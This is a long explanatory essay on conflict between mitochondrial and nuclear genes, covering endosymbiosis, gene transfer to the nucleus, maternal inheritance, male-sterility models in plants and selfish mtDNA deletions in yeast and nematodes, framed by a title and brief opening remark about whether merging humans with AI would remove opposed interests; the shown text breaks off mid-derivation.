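# Conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes, and what it implies for merging humans with AI

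## How mitochondria joined the cell and why they kept some genes

Mitochondria are small structures inside the cells of animals, plants, fungi and most other complex organisms. They use oxygen to release energy from food and store it in ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. They descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell well over a billion years ago, an arrangement biologists call endosymbiosis. They still carry a small set of their own genes, the mitochondrial genome or mtDNA. In an animal cell, all the other genes are on chromosomes in the nucleus.

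Mitochondrial and nuclear genes build and run the same machinery, but they are inherited differently. In most species, mitochondria pass only from mother to offspring, while nuclear genes come from both parents. Some genetic changes therefore help one set of genes spread at the expense of the other, which biologists call mitonuclear conflict. The merger of mitochondria with their host cell is the closest known between two organisms and one of the oldest, so it is a useful test of the idea that humans and AI systems would no longer have opposed interests once they were integrated tightly enough.

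### A bacterium inside an archaeon

Mitochondria descended from bacteria, and this is about as certain as anything that old can be. mtDNA includes genes for ribosomal RNA, a core component of ribosomes, which build proteins. All cellular life has some version of these genes, so biologists can compare their sequences to place an organism on the tree of life. *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* recounts how researchers used the slowly changing versions in plant mitochondria to trace mitochondrial ancestry to one class of bacteria, the Alphaproteobacteria.

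The host's identity is less certain, but it probably belonged to the archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. In *Asgard archaea*, Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira (2026) describe the Asgard group, discovered about a decade ago, as the closest known relatives of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and the likely host lineage. An archaeal host doesn't easily explain why eukaryotes build their membranes from the same kind of lipids as bacteria, since archaea use different ones. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* mentions models that explain this with two mergers, in which a bacterium first engulfed an Asgard archaeon and the combined cell later took in the ancestor of mitochondria.

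No fossils record the merger, so its date comes from molecular clocks, which use fossils of known age to convert differences between gene sequences into time. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) estimated that the lineage that led to mitochondria split from its nearest sampled bacterial relatives 2.37 to 2.13 billion years ago, and that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, which already had mitochondria, lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. The merger happened between these two points. To narrow the range, they also dated duplications of individual genes. Genes of alphaproteobacterial origin began to duplicate about 2.2 billion years ago, and the early duplicates include parts of the apparatus that brings proteins into mitochondria, so the symbiosis was probably under way by then.

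Other clocks give different dates for the last common ancestor. Those in the earlier studies that Kay and colleagues list range from 2.39 to 0.95 billion years ago. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* (Sandin, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1.78 billion years ago, close to the age of the oldest unambiguous eukaryote fossils (about 1.75 billion years), but including a single disputed fossil moved the estimate back to 2.05 billion. A fair summary is that the merger happened around two billion years ago, give or take a few hundred million.

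Researchers also dispute what the host was like. Kay and colleagues conclude that it already had internal membranes, an elaborate cytoskeleton and the beginnings of a nucleus before the bacterium arrived. Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, doubts this order. He argues that the bacterium had evolved alongside oxygen but the host had not, so the bacterium's arrival would have exposed the host's DNA to a burst of damaging oxygen by-products. On a molecular clock, a short period of rapid mutation looks like a long period of slow change, so the host's gene duplications would seem much older than they are. He adds that nobody has found a living lineage that descends from those complex hosts and never had mitochondria. The Asgard archaea that researchers have grown have no visible internal compartments, but they have long protrusions and live by exchanging nutrients with their neighbours. Speijer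 proposes that such a cell entangled a bacterium more or less by accident. He grants that most of the field disagrees with him.

Even by the youngest estimate, mitochondria and their host cells have had more than 900 million years to adjust to each other, so this disagreement matters little for the question of shared interests.

### How the genes moved

A free-living bacterium typically has thousands of genes, while human mtDNA has 37. Some of the missing genes disappeared because a bacterium living inside a cell no longer needed them. Host genes took over the jobs of others. Many of the rest moved to the nucleus.

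Mitochondria sometimes break down and release their DNA, and fragments of it end up in the chromosomes. Most of these fragments do nothing. A transferred gene becomes useful only if it lands near sequences that switch it on in the nucleus, and usually only if it also picks up a sequence that directs its protein back to the mitochondrion. The cell then has two working copies for a while. In 1999, Adams and colleagues found that some legume species had active copies of cox2, a respiratory gene, in both the mitochondria and the nucleus, while in others one copy or the other had gone silent. Because the cell needs only one working copy, mutation eventually disables one of the two. If the nuclear copy fails, the process can start again. If the mitochondrial copy is lost, the gene rarely returns to the mitochondria, so over long periods genes accumulate in the nucleus.

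Selection may have pushed in the same direction. *Selfish Mitonuclear Conflict* (Havird, Forsythe and colleagues, 2019) reviews two possibilities. One is that sexual reproduction reshuffles nuclear genes, but not most mitochondrial genes, and this reshuffling makes it easier for selection to separate good mutations from bad ones. The other is that an mtDNA molecule that has lost a redundant gene is shorter, so it may copy itself faster and displace the intact version. Researchers don't yet know how much each contributed.

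Proteins from the transferred genes are now made outside the mitochondrion and have to cross its two membranes. Ribosomes in the main body of the cell make each one as a precursor, often with a short signal sequence at the front. Receptors on the mitochondrion's outer membrane bind the signal and pass the unfolded chain through a channel. A second channel takes it across the inner membrane, where an electrical charge draws the signal through and a molecular motor pulls in the rest. An enzyme then cuts off the signal, and the protein folds into its working shape. Components of the motor and the cutting enzyme are among the early duplicates that Kay and colleagues dated, which suggests that cells began importing proteins this way soon after the merger.

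Human mtDNA has 37 genes, according to *MtDNA deletions and aging* (Sprason, Tucker and Clancy, 2024). Of these, 22 encode transfer RNAs and 2 encode ribosomal RNAs, all used to make proteins inside the mitochondrion. The other 13 encode proteins, all of which are parts of the respiratory machinery. Counts of the mitochondrial proteins that come from nuclear genes vary with the method. *Clinical Insights into Mitochondrial Neurodevelopmental and Neurodegenerative Disorders* gives 1,158, and *Mitochondrial DNA Damage and Its Repair Mechanisms in Aging Oocytes* gives about 1,500. By either count, mtDNA encodes about one per cent of all mitochondrial proteins. Nuclear genes also encode the enzymes that copy mtDNA, and Havird and colleagues report that this is true of all eukaryotes.

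### Why any genes stayed

Keeping a separate genome for 13 proteins requires a lot of extra machinery. The textbook *Molecular Biology of the Cell* estimates that more than 90 nuclear genes exist only to keep such a genetic system running, and says that no compelling reason for the arrangement is apparent. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

John Allen proposed the best-known explanation in 1993. Respiration passes electrons along a chain of protein complexes, and if one complex runs short, electrons back up and can escape to form damaging by-products. A cell contains hundreds of mitochondria, and only some of them may be short of a given part at any moment. If the gene for that part is inside the mitochondrion, the state of the electron chain can switch it on only where the part is needed. The product of a nuclear gene would go to every mitochondrion in the cell. On this account,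 the RNA genes stay because the few remaining protein genes are useless without them.

Another explanation is that some of the 13 proteins would be hard to import. Several repel water strongly and cross the inner membrane many times. If the main body of the cell made them, they might clump together, jam the import channels or end up in the wrong membrane. In animals, moving genes to the nucleus is harder still because mitochondria read the genetic code slightly differently. One three-letter codon that adds an amino acid in mitochondria means "stop" in nuclear genes, so many transferred genes would produce only a truncated protein.

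The evidence does not clearly favor one of these ideas over the others. Allen's hypothesis predicts that a mitochondrion with no respiratory chain to regulate will eventually lose its genome, and Havird and colleagues note that the only lineages without any mtDNA do lack electron transport. But those lineages also no longer need the proteins that are hardest to import, so the import hypothesis predicts the same thing. Johnston and Williams, who compared gene loss across eukaryotes in 2016, found that the genes kept most often encode proteins at the structural core of their complexes. That fits local control of assembly, but core proteins also tend to be the most deeply embedded in the membrane, so the import hypothesis could explain the pattern too. The explanations are compatible, and several may be partly right. *Cytonuclear integration and co-evolution* still lists the matter among the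 field's classic open questions.

### Inheritance through the mother, mostly

Havird and colleagues estimate that a mature mammalian egg has about 200,000 copies of mtDNA, although the estimates for healthy human eggs in *Effects of adverse fertility-related factors on mitochondrial DNA in the oocyte* range from 20,000 to just over a million. Estimates for sperm vary even more. Havird and colleagues say that a mammalian sperm may have fewer than 100 copies, and other reviews give 10 to 1,000. Sawant, Mann and Pilsner (2026), in *Sperm mitochondrial DNA copy number*, expect very few copies in a mature human sperm, if any, and point out that laboratories have no common standard for measuring them. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, a co-author of a 2023 study, went further in Progress Educational Trust's *Mitochondrial DNA maternally inherited due to absence in mature sperm*, saying that each sperm brings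 about 100 mitochondria into the egg but that these contain no mtDNA.

The egg then destroys the father's mitochondria as well. Across species, several overlapping mechanisms remove mtDNA while sperm are forming, keep the father's mitochondria out of the egg, or break them down after fertilisation. A common explanation is that inheritance through one parent, called uniparental inheritance, limits competition between different mitochondrial genomes in the same body.

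Offspring usually inherit mitochondria from the mother, but there are many exceptions. Male flies, mice and sheep occasionally pass on some mtDNA. In certain mussels and clams, mothers transmit one mitochondrial lineage and fathers transmit another to their sons. Some plants inherit mitochondria from the father, and many separate plant lineages inherit them from both parents at least occasionally. Havird and colleagues warn that there are few or no studies of many major groups of eukaryotes. There are reports of paternal transmission in humans too, but Sawant and colleagues describe them as rare and controversial.

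Heteroplasmy is the presence of more than one type of mitochondrial genome in a single cell or body. It occurs when an offspring receives two kinds of mtDNA, or when a new mutation arises in one copy among thousands. Most individuals are heteroplasmic at some point in their lives, if only slightly.

### Interest, conflict and incompatibility

Biologists often say that a trait is in a gene's evolutionary interest, meaning only that the trait raises the gene's transmission to later generations. Suppose a mutation in a nuclear gene gives mice thicker fur, and in a cold valley the thick-furred mice leave more young. Copies of the mutated gene become more common, so thicker fur is in its interest. It is also in the interest of a thick-furred female's mtDNA, because she has more offspring to inherit that mtDNA. The two sets of genes usually share an interest in this way, since both benefit when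 a mother is healthy and fertile.

Havird and colleagues use the word "conflict" only for cases where selection pushes the two genomes in opposite directions. For example, a mitochondrial mutation that gives a female slightly more daughters but makes all her sons sterile can spread, because sons don't pass on mtDNA anyway. But sterile sons can't pass on her nuclear genes either, so selection favours any nuclear change that restores their fertility.

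Mitochondrial and nuclear genes can also be incompatible without being in conflict. They adapt to each other differently in different populations, so a hybrid can inherit genes that work poorly together. In 2013, Meiklejohn and colleagues traced one such case in fruit flies to a mitochondrial transfer RNA and the nuclear-encoded enzyme that works with it. Flies with the mismatched pair developed poorly, and the mismatch benefited neither gene.

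In practice the two can look alike, because both can show up as sick or sterile hybrids. Havird and colleagues give the example of flowering plants, in which a cross often produces offspring that make no pollen. The cause is frequently a mitochondrial variant that already interfered with pollen production in its home population, where nuclear genes had evolved to suppress it. The cross removes those nuclear genes, and the variant then blocks pollen production. A failed hybrid is therefore weak evidence of conflict until someone has worked out which genes benefit from the failure.

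Mitochondria and their host cells depend on each other, and the case for conflict between them does not require playing this down. Mitochondria cannot copy their own DNA without nuclear genes. Several of the enzyme complexes that carry out respiration combine parts from both genomes, and they fail if either genome's parts are missing. A few eukaryotes have lost their mitochondria, but the loss would kill an animal or a plant. It is unsettled whether this dependence removes every opposed interest between the partners or only most of them.

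## Why genes inherited by different routes have different interests

A plant passes on its mitochondrial and nuclear genes by different routes, and this alone can put the two sets of genes in conflict. The simplest case is a hermaphrodite, which makes both seeds and pollen. It passes on its nuclear genes through its own seeds and through the seeds its pollen fertilises on other plants. In most species, it passes on its mitochondrial genes only through its own seeds.

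### Counting copies

In a large population where every seed comes from a cross between two plants and pollen is never scarce, each seed has one mother and one father, so an average hermaphrodite makes one unit of seed and fathers one unit on other plants. If a mutation stops some plants from making pollen, those plants are male-sterile, and in effect female. A male-sterile plant may have resources left over for seeds, so we write its seed output as 1 + k units, where k is its seed advantage.

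If the mutation is in the mtDNA, all the plant's seeds carry it. The male-sterile plant passes its mtDNA to 1 + k units of seed, compared with 1 unit for a hermaphrodite. Pollen adds nothing to either total, so the mutation spreads whenever k is above 0.

If the mutation is in the nucleus, each seed has only a 50% chance of inheriting it. In a hermaphrodite, a single copy of a nuclear gene reaches half of the seeds the plant makes and half of the seeds it fathers, for a total of ½ + ½ = 1. A male-sterile plant fathers no seeds, so its total is (1 + k)/2. This is more than 1 only if k is above 1, so the plant has to make more than twice as many seeds as a hermaphrodite for the mutation to spread. Havird and colleagues likewise write that a mitochondrial variant that ends male function can spread if it benefits females slightly, while a nuclear one has to at least double their reproductive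 output.

The two genomes are in conflict when k is between 0 and 1. Selection removes the mutation from either genome when k is below 0, and favours it in either genome, at least at first, when k is above 1.

The agreement when k is above 1 doesn't last, because each remaining hermaphrodite fathers more seeds as male-sterile plants become common. In this model, a nuclear sterility gene stops spreading when male-sterile plants make up (k − 1)/(2k) of the population. That limit is one sixth when k = 1.5, and it is below one half for any k. A mitochondrial sterility gene has no such limit, because fathering seeds doesn't pass it on.

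### A seed advantage of ten per cent

Let k be 0.1, and start with 10,000 plants, of which 100 are male-sterile. Each of the 9,900 hermaphrodites makes 100 seeds and each male-sterile plant makes 110, for a total of 1,001,000. If the sterility gene is mitochondrial, all 11,000 seeds from the male-sterile plants inherit it, and the share of male-sterile plants rises from 1 to 1.1 per cent. If it is a dominant nuclear gene, only 5,500 seeds inherit it, and the share falls to 0.55 per cent. The same arithmetic over more generations gives these percentages of male-sterile plants:

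| Generation | Mitochondrial sterility gene | Nuclear sterility gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.0025% |
| 25 | 9.9% | practically none |
| 50 | 54% | practically none |
| 100 | 99% | practically none |

The mitochondrial gene spreads slowly while it is rare and is in more than half the population by generation 49. The later rows are unrealistic, because a population with so few pollen producers would leave many seeds unfertilised. *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1981) points out that a pollen shortage slows the spread but doesn't stop it. If the shortage affects all plants equally, male-sterile ones still make ten per cent more seeds than the rest. Unless nuclear genes restore pollen production, the mutation can keep spreading while the population shrinks.

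A ten per cent advantage is plausible. Male-sterile plants range from doing barely better than hermaphrodites to making more than twice as many seeds per flower, according to reading notes on the research literature posted by senecio7 (2009).

### What selfing changes

Many hermaphrodite plants self, meaning they fertilise some of their own seeds. Selfed offspring often do worse than outcrossed ones, an effect called inbreeding depression, because they are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful mutation. A male-sterile plant can't self, so it avoids this loss.

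Suppose half of a hermaphrodite plant's seeds are self-fertilized, and 60% of the selfed offspring die as a result. Of 100 seeds, all 50 outcrossed ones survive and 20 of the 50 selfed ones do, so the plant has 70 surviving offspring with its mtDNA. A male-sterile plant with 100 seeds, all outcrossed, has 100 surviving offspring, and with only 75 seeds it would still have more than the hermaphrodite. A mitochondrial gene that causes male sterility can therefore spread even if it reduces the number of seeds.

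Nuclear genes do better from selfing, because a selfed seed gets both halves of its nuclear genome from the same plant. The hermaphrodite passes one half-genome to each of its 50 outcrossed seeds, two to each of the 20 surviving selfed seeds, and one to each of the about 50 seeds it fathers on other plants, for a total of 140. A male-sterile plant passes one half-genome to each of its seeds, so it needs more than 140 seeds to pass on more, which requires k to be greater than 0.4.

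In general, a mitochondrial sterility gene spreads when k is above −rd, and a nuclear one when k is above 1 − 2rd. Schultz's *Partial male sterility and the evolution of nuclear gynodioecy in plants* gives the nuclear condition and notes that once rd is above 0.5, the nuclear gene can spread even if male-sterile plants produce no extra seeds. The mitochondrial threshold remains lower, but the range of k in which the two genes conflict has narrowed from a width of 1 to 1 − rd.

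These formulas assume that selfing uses up no pollen that would have fertilised other plants. The nuclear formula also assumes that a plant is either fully fertile or fully sterile. Schultz modelled sterility genes that reduce pollen in plants with one copy and remove it in plants with two. When the one-copy plants selfed as much as before, male-sterile plants could need to make 20 to 50 times as many seeds as a hermaphrodite for the gene to spread. When the one-copy plants selfed less and inbreeding depression was high, the gene could spread even if male-sterile plants made no seeds, because the one-copy plants did so well. The twofold rule is exact only for simple cases, such as a fully dominant gene. Plants don't carry paired copies of mtDNA, one from each parent, so this complication doesn't arise for a mitochondrial gene.

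### How much male function counts

The same counting works for species with separate sexes. The table below covers animals whose females have two X chromosomes and whose males have an X and a Y. Autosomes are all the other chromosomes in the nucleus. The weight on male function is the share of a gene's copies in the next generation that came from fathers.

| Genes | Weight on male function | Weight on female function |
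|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial | 0 | 1 |
| X-linked | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Autosomal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y-linked | 1 | 0 |

Fathers pass on no mitochondria, so the mitochondrial weight is 0. Every offspring gets half its autosomes from each parent, so the autosomal weight is one half. A daughter gets one X from each parent and a son gets his only X from his mother, so one of their three X chromosomes came from the father, and the X-linked weight is one third. The Y passes only from father to son. *Adaptive co‐evolution of mitochondria and the Y‐chromosome* points out that females have no Y, so a Y-linked gene can harm them only indirectly, through its effects on males.

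A mutation spreads if its effects on the two sexes, multiplied by these weights, add up to more than zero. Suppose a single copy reduces male reproductive success by 10 per cent and raises female success by 6 per cent. For a mitochondrial gene the sum is +6. For an X-linked gene it is 4 − 3.3, or about +0.7, so the mutation still spreads. For an autosomal gene it is 3 − 5 = −2, and the mutation disappears. A Y-linked gene has no effect in females, so its sum is −10.

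Hitchcock and Gardner (2020), in *A gene's-eye view of sexual antagonism*, warn against predicting the outcome from the weights alone, because the size of the effect in each sex also matters. A mutation on a male's single X has its full effect, but one on either of a female's two X chromosomes may have only half. If the mutation in the example raised female success by 3 per cent instead of 6, the X-linked sum would be 2 − 3.3, and selection would remove it. This explains why earlier models had found that X chromosomes often favour mutations that help males, despite the higher weight on females. For mitochondrial genes, the size of the effect in males makes no difference, because males have a weight of zero.

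A male does not pass his mtDNA to his offspring, but his sisters carry the same mtDNA, so a mitochondrial gene can gain or lose through his effect on them. If males mate with close relatives, their fertility also affects how many offspring those females have, so Cosmides and Tooby limit their claim about males to outbreeding species. They also suggest that some mitochondrial genes make males more prone to disease because a dead brother leaves more food for his sisters. That is possible, but weak selection on mitochondrial genes in males would produce the same pattern even if sisters did not benefit.

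### From Lewis to genomes in conflict

Botanists observed the effects of this conflict well before there was a theory to explain them. Cosmides and Tooby credit Darwin with noticing, in 1877, that male-sterile plants make more seeds. According to McCauley and Olson (2008), in *Do Recent Findings in Plant Mitochondrial Molecular and Population Genetics Have Implications*, Darwin was puzzled by gynodioecy, the coexistence of females and hermaphrodites in one population. Carl Correns, one of the botanists who rediscovered Mendel's laws, later found that part of the cause is inherited outside the nucleus. Biologists now call this cytoplasmic male sterility, because the genes responsible are in the cytoplasm, which is everything in the cell outside the nucleus. These genes are usually mitochondrial.

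According to senecio7's notes, the British plant geneticist Dan Lewis pointed out in 1941 that a cytoplasmic sterility gene that improves seed production will keep spreading until something checks it. McCauley and Olson credit him with establishing gynodioecy as an example of genetic conflict. Schultz traces the standard model of nuclear sterility to Lewis and to 1970s work by Lloyd and by Charlesworth and Charlesworth.

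Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the argument from pollen to whole genomes. They divided an organism's genes into coreplicons, sets of genes whose transmission is highest under the same conditions. Autosomes, maternally transmitted cytoplasmic genes and sex chromosomes fall into different coreplicons because they take different routes between generations. In a hermaphroditic plant, transmission of autosomal genes is highest when the plant divides its effort equally between male and female functions, while transmission of cytoplasmic genes is highest when all of it goes into eggs. As evidence of such conflict, they cited a 1972 review that found cytoplasmic male sterility in 140 species of flowering plants.

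Cosmides and Tooby also argued against the idea of a "parliament of the genes", in which the majority of genes can always suppress a few that act against them. A suppressor has to arise by mutation before selection can favour it, and nothing guarantees that the right one will appear in time. They concluded that conflict between coreplicons has no necessary end point. Some of their other proposals are much more speculative, including the idea that eggs are large and sperm are small because of competition between cytoplasmic genes.

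Later researchers took up the approach. Frank (1989), in *The evolutionary dynamics of cytoplasmic male sterility*, studied wild plants, whose populations often contain several types of mtDNA that cause sterility in different ways. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) say conflict within genomes is a growing part of the explanation for poor adaptation and human disease. They argue that some traits can be explained only by the interests of particular genes, not as adaptations of the whole organism.

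### When the interests coincide

This conflict would disappear if both genomes were inherited by the same route. Under clonal reproduction, each offspring gets a copy of the parent's whole nuclear genome along with its mitochondria. A clonal plant doesn't need pollen to pass on its genes, and a mutation that gives it ten per cent more offspring gives all its genes ten per cent more copies. Different mtDNA copies inside the plant can still compete with each other, but that is a separate problem.

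Interests would also coincide if plants reproduced sexually but fathers passed on mtDNA as often as mothers. Suppose each seed gets all its mtDNA from one parent, the father with probability m and the mother otherwise. A hermaphrodite passes its mtDNA to a fraction 1 − m of the seeds it makes and a fraction m of the seeds it fathers, for a total of 1. A male-sterile plant fathers no seeds, so its total is (1 + k)(1 − m). A mitochondrial sterility gene then spreads only if k is above m/(1 − m). This threshold is 0 when m is 0, as before, and 1 when m is one half, as for a nuclear gene. If fathers supply the mtDNA of one seed in a hundred, the threshold is about 0.01, so occasional inheritance from the father barely reduces the conflict. McCauley and Olson review evidence that such inheritance in plants may be more common than biologists once believed, so the size of m matters in practice.

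Complete selfing has a similar effect, provided no pollen arrives from other plants. If a plant's own pollen fails, the plant leaves no offspring, and its mtDNA disappears along with its nuclear genes.

Sometimes only part of the nuclear genome is inherited by the same route as mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA). In birds, females have a Z and a W chromosome and males have two Zs. Moran notes in *Resetting the rules* that the W passes from mother to daughter together with the mtDNA. Sons pass on neither, so W-linked and mitochondrial genes have the same interest in the sex of the offspring, which autosomal genes in the same bird may not share.

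Circumstances can also align interests for a time. In species with separate sexes, the conflict is often over how many offspring become daughters. Mitochondrial genes always gain from more daughters. Autosomal genes gain from more of whichever sex is rarer, because its members have more offspring on average. Cosmides and Tooby note that when males are in excess, selection on both sets of genes favours daughters. Once females are more common, selection on autosomal genes favours sons, while selection on mitochondrial genes still favours daughters.

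The two genomes' dependence on each other makes conflict rarer, because most mutations that damage mitochondria also damage seed production. For those mutations k is negative, and selection removes them from both genomes. But when a mutation stops pollen without harming seeds, this dependence does not change the thresholds above.

### Do genes have interests at all?

Some biologists object that talk of genes' interests is a misleading metaphor. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) reviews the dispute. In 2006 the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth complained that genes do not "want" anything and that evolution is a mechanical process of changing gene frequencies. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warned that thinking in terms of little agents with agendas is sometimes useful but hard to stop, even for people who know it is a metaphor.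 Richard Dawkins, who made this way of talking famous, had defended it as shorthand that biologists can always translate back into statements about which genes become more common.

Suppose male-sterile plants make 1 + k times as many seeds as other plants. If mtDNA causes the sterility and a fraction p of plants are male-sterile, the fraction in the next generation is p(1 + k)/(1 + kp). If a dominant nuclear gene causes it and the fraction is x, the fraction in the next generation is x(1 + k)/(2 + 2kx). With k = 0.1, p rises and x falls. A different nuclear gene can restore pollen to plants with the sterility mtDNA. While most plants are still fertile, a copy of this restoring gene in such a plant leaves about 1 copy of itself, while a copy of the ordinary version leaves 0.55, so the restoring gene becomes more common.

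Here, "opposed interests" means only that selection favors genes with opposite effects, such as a mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production and a nuclear gene that restores it. *Nuclear–mitochondrial epistasis* describes conflict this way throughout, using the average reproductive success of each nuclear and mitochondrial variant, with no reference to goals.

The critics are still right that asking only what would benefit a gene can give the wrong answer. For a nuclear gene, this reasoning implies that male sterility has to double seed production, but it misses Schultz's cases in which the true threshold was far higher or absent. Ågren and Patten recommend using the language of interests to work out where selection is acting, then checking the answer with a formal genetic model.

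## Competition between mitochondrial genomes inside one body

Most individuals are heteroplasmic at some point, meaning they carry both mutant and intact copies of mtDNA, although the models of male sterility treat all the mtDNA in a plant as identical. If the mutant copies replicate more than the others, their share of the body's mtDNA grows, even if the mutation weakens the body.

### Selection at two levels

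Selection within a body favors the mtDNA copies that replicate most, while selection between bodies favors the copies that best support respiration, because organisms that carry them leave more offspring. Biologists call a mutation selfish when it gains copies within bodies without helping the organism.

The two kinds of selection can conflict because all the copies of mtDNA in a cell benefit from the ATP that working copies help produce through respiration. Even copies that no longer encode working parts share this benefit, but extra replication benefits only the copy that replicates. Havird and colleagues report that David Haig called this the "tragedy of the cytoplasmic commons", after the problem of shared pasture that every farmer has a reason to overgraze.

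The effect appears in human muscle within a single lifetime. Sprason and colleagues describe a study of muscle from people who had died, in which the share of fibres with a faulty respiratory chain rose from 6 per cent at age 49 to 31 per cent at age 92. Some mtDNA in the faulty fibres had lost up to 90 per cent of its length, and the researchers found no full-length copies there. Judging by mathematical models, random sorting of mitochondria during division can't explain how far such deletions spread. Researchers still dispute whether the deletions contribute to ageing. Muscle doesn't pass its mtDNA to children, so these mutants disappear when the person dies. A mutant can spread through an animal population only if it gets into eggs.

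### How one copy outreplicates the others

Shorter mtDNA is copied faster, which may have helped move genes to the nucleus but may also spread harmful deletions. Length can't fully explain which mtDNA spreads, because Havird and colleagues cite evidence that larger mtDNA sometimes has the advantage within fruit flies.

Replication origins, the sequences where copying begins, may matter more. A mutant with extra or more active origins can attract more of the copying enzymes. Ma and O'Farrell (2016), in *Selfish drive can trump function when animal mitochondrial genomes compete*, studied fruit flies that carried two types of mtDNA. According to Havird and colleagues, a region that encodes no proteins but includes the replication origin determined which type spread.

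A mutant can also benefit from the way a cell regulates its mtDNA. When mitochondria perform poorly, the cell may respond by replicating the mtDNA inside them. If that mtDNA is faulty, this produces more faulty copies, and performance falls further. Havird and colleagues call this a moral hazard, a term from insurance for protection that encourages the behaviour it covers. They cite a mutant in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that lacks about 3,100 DNA letters and may spread in this way. In nematodes, a stress-response protein called ATFS-1 helps the copying enzyme bind to mutant mtDNA, according to work cited in *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* (Kashko, Muravyov and colleagues, 2025).

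Mitochondria often fuse and divide, so a mutant genome in one mitochondrion can reach others. *Resolving the Enigma of the Clonal Expansion of mtDNA Deletions* (2018) notes that fusion also lets mutants draw on a common pool of ATP and nutrients. This sharing explains why selection against mutants is weak, but not why they would gain an advantage. The paper concludes that no one had yet definitively identified the mechanism behind their spread in ageing tissue.

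### Petite mutants in yeast

Baker's yeast is convenient for studying this competition because it can live by fermentation when its mitochondria can't respire. Cells without working respiration grow slowly and form small colonies, so geneticists call them petite. Most petite mutants have large deletions in their mtDNA. Both parents contribute mtDNA when yeast cells mate, so a researcher can put mutant and intact copies in the same cell by crossing two strains.

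In *Conflicting levels of selection in the accumulation of mitochondrial defects*, Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke (2002) made yeast strains that carried both petite and intact mtDNA and grew them in populations of different sizes. Their model predicted that the petite copies would take over only where selection between cells was weak. As predicted, cells lost the ability to respire only in small populations, where this selection is weaker. As a control, they followed mtDNA mutations that make yeast resistant to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. These mutations did not tend to become more or less common at any population size, so small populations don't favour every mitochondrial mutation.

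In *Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations*, Jasmin and Zeyl (2014) found few selfish mutants in a large sample of new petite mutants. But selfish mutants evolved when they forced yeast to mate with unrelated partners, even though the researchers repeatedly cut the populations to small numbers, which limits the supply of new mutations. Each mating puts mutant mtDNA into a cell with a fresh set of intact copies, so even a rare mutant gets repeated chances to spread.

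Kashko and colleagues measured the advantage more directly. They crossed 22 petite strains with a normal strain and counted the offspring that couldn't grow on glycerol, a food that yeast can use only by respiring. Between 19.4 and 90.2 per cent of the offspring were petite, depending on the strain. An older strain produced about 99 per cent petite offspring. It had kept only about 2,200 letters of mtDNA, from a region flanked by two replication origins.

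Such high figures may arise because petite cells bring more mtDNA to the cross, or because their mtDNA replicates more once the two types share a cell. Kashko and colleagues found that strains with more mtDNA produced more petite offspring. They then simulated the crosses assuming no replication advantage. Most strains produced more petite offspring than this simulation predicted, so both reasons probably apply. The estimated advantage depends on the model's assumptions, such as how much intact mtDNA a cell needs to grow normally, but the average advantage remained when the researchers varied them.

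The researchers found no correlation between the length of the remaining mtDNA and the share of petite offspring, which counts against the idea that shorter molecules win simply by replicating faster, though further deletions within the strains could have hidden a correlation. When they retested 76 petite strains after more generations, the share of petite offspring had risen by about 6 percentage points on average. A new deletion may have little advantage at first and gain one through later mutations, which may explain why Jasmin and Zeyl found few selfish mutants among new petites.

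### Deletions in nematodes

Nematodes can't live by fermentation as yeast can, so an mtDNA copy that disables respiration can't replace all the others, but it can still become common. *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large* (Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues, 2015) describes a relative of *C. elegans* whose wild strains often carry mtDNA with a deletion of about 870 letters that removes part of the respiratory gene *nad5*. The share of mtDNA with this deletion grows by about 1 per cent per generation relative to intact copies.

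The researchers took six wild strains and bred each one in populations of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 worms, with five replicates of each combination. They kept these 120 lines for up to 50 generations and checked the mtDNA every five. Besides the original deletion, they found nine new ones, almost all in small populations:

| Worms per generation | Lines | Lines with a new deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11 |
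| 10 | 30 | 7 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0 |

Some of these deletions appeared in several lines of the same strain, so they were probably already present at low levels in the ancestors. The original deletion tended to become more common in the small populations of four strains, but it sometimes declined in the largest populations. In one strain, 6 of 25 samples from the first 20 generations had no detectable deletion, compared with 12 of 25 from generations 30 to 50. Populations of 100 and 1,000 did not differ significantly, so the main contrast is between lines of ten worms or fewer and larger ones.

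The harm to the worms is harder to establish. In one strain, up to half of the mtDNA carried the deletion at the start, and three of the five single-worm lines died out. But a different strain with just as much deleted mtDNA lost no worms between transfers. Howe and Denver (2008), in *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, found that wild strains with more of the deletion had fewer offspring, but the strains also differ in other genes. The evidence is clearer in *C. elegans*, where Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson (2024), in *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans*, describe a 499-letter deletion that rose to 90 per cent of the mtDNA within cells while significantly reducing the worms' fitness.

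This competition also occurs outside laboratories. Kashko and colleagues cite a study of starlings in Australia, in which one of two mtDNA types had a moderate advantage inside cells but reduced the birds' fitness.

### Why small populations favour the selfish copy

Let p be the share of a worm's mtDNA that carries a deletion. Suppose replication raises this share to p + sp(1 − p) in the worm's offspring, and the worm has 1 − cp times as many offspring as one without the deletion. Here s is the deletion's replication advantage and c is its cost to the worm. If both are small, the average share in a large population changes each generation by about

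sW − cV.

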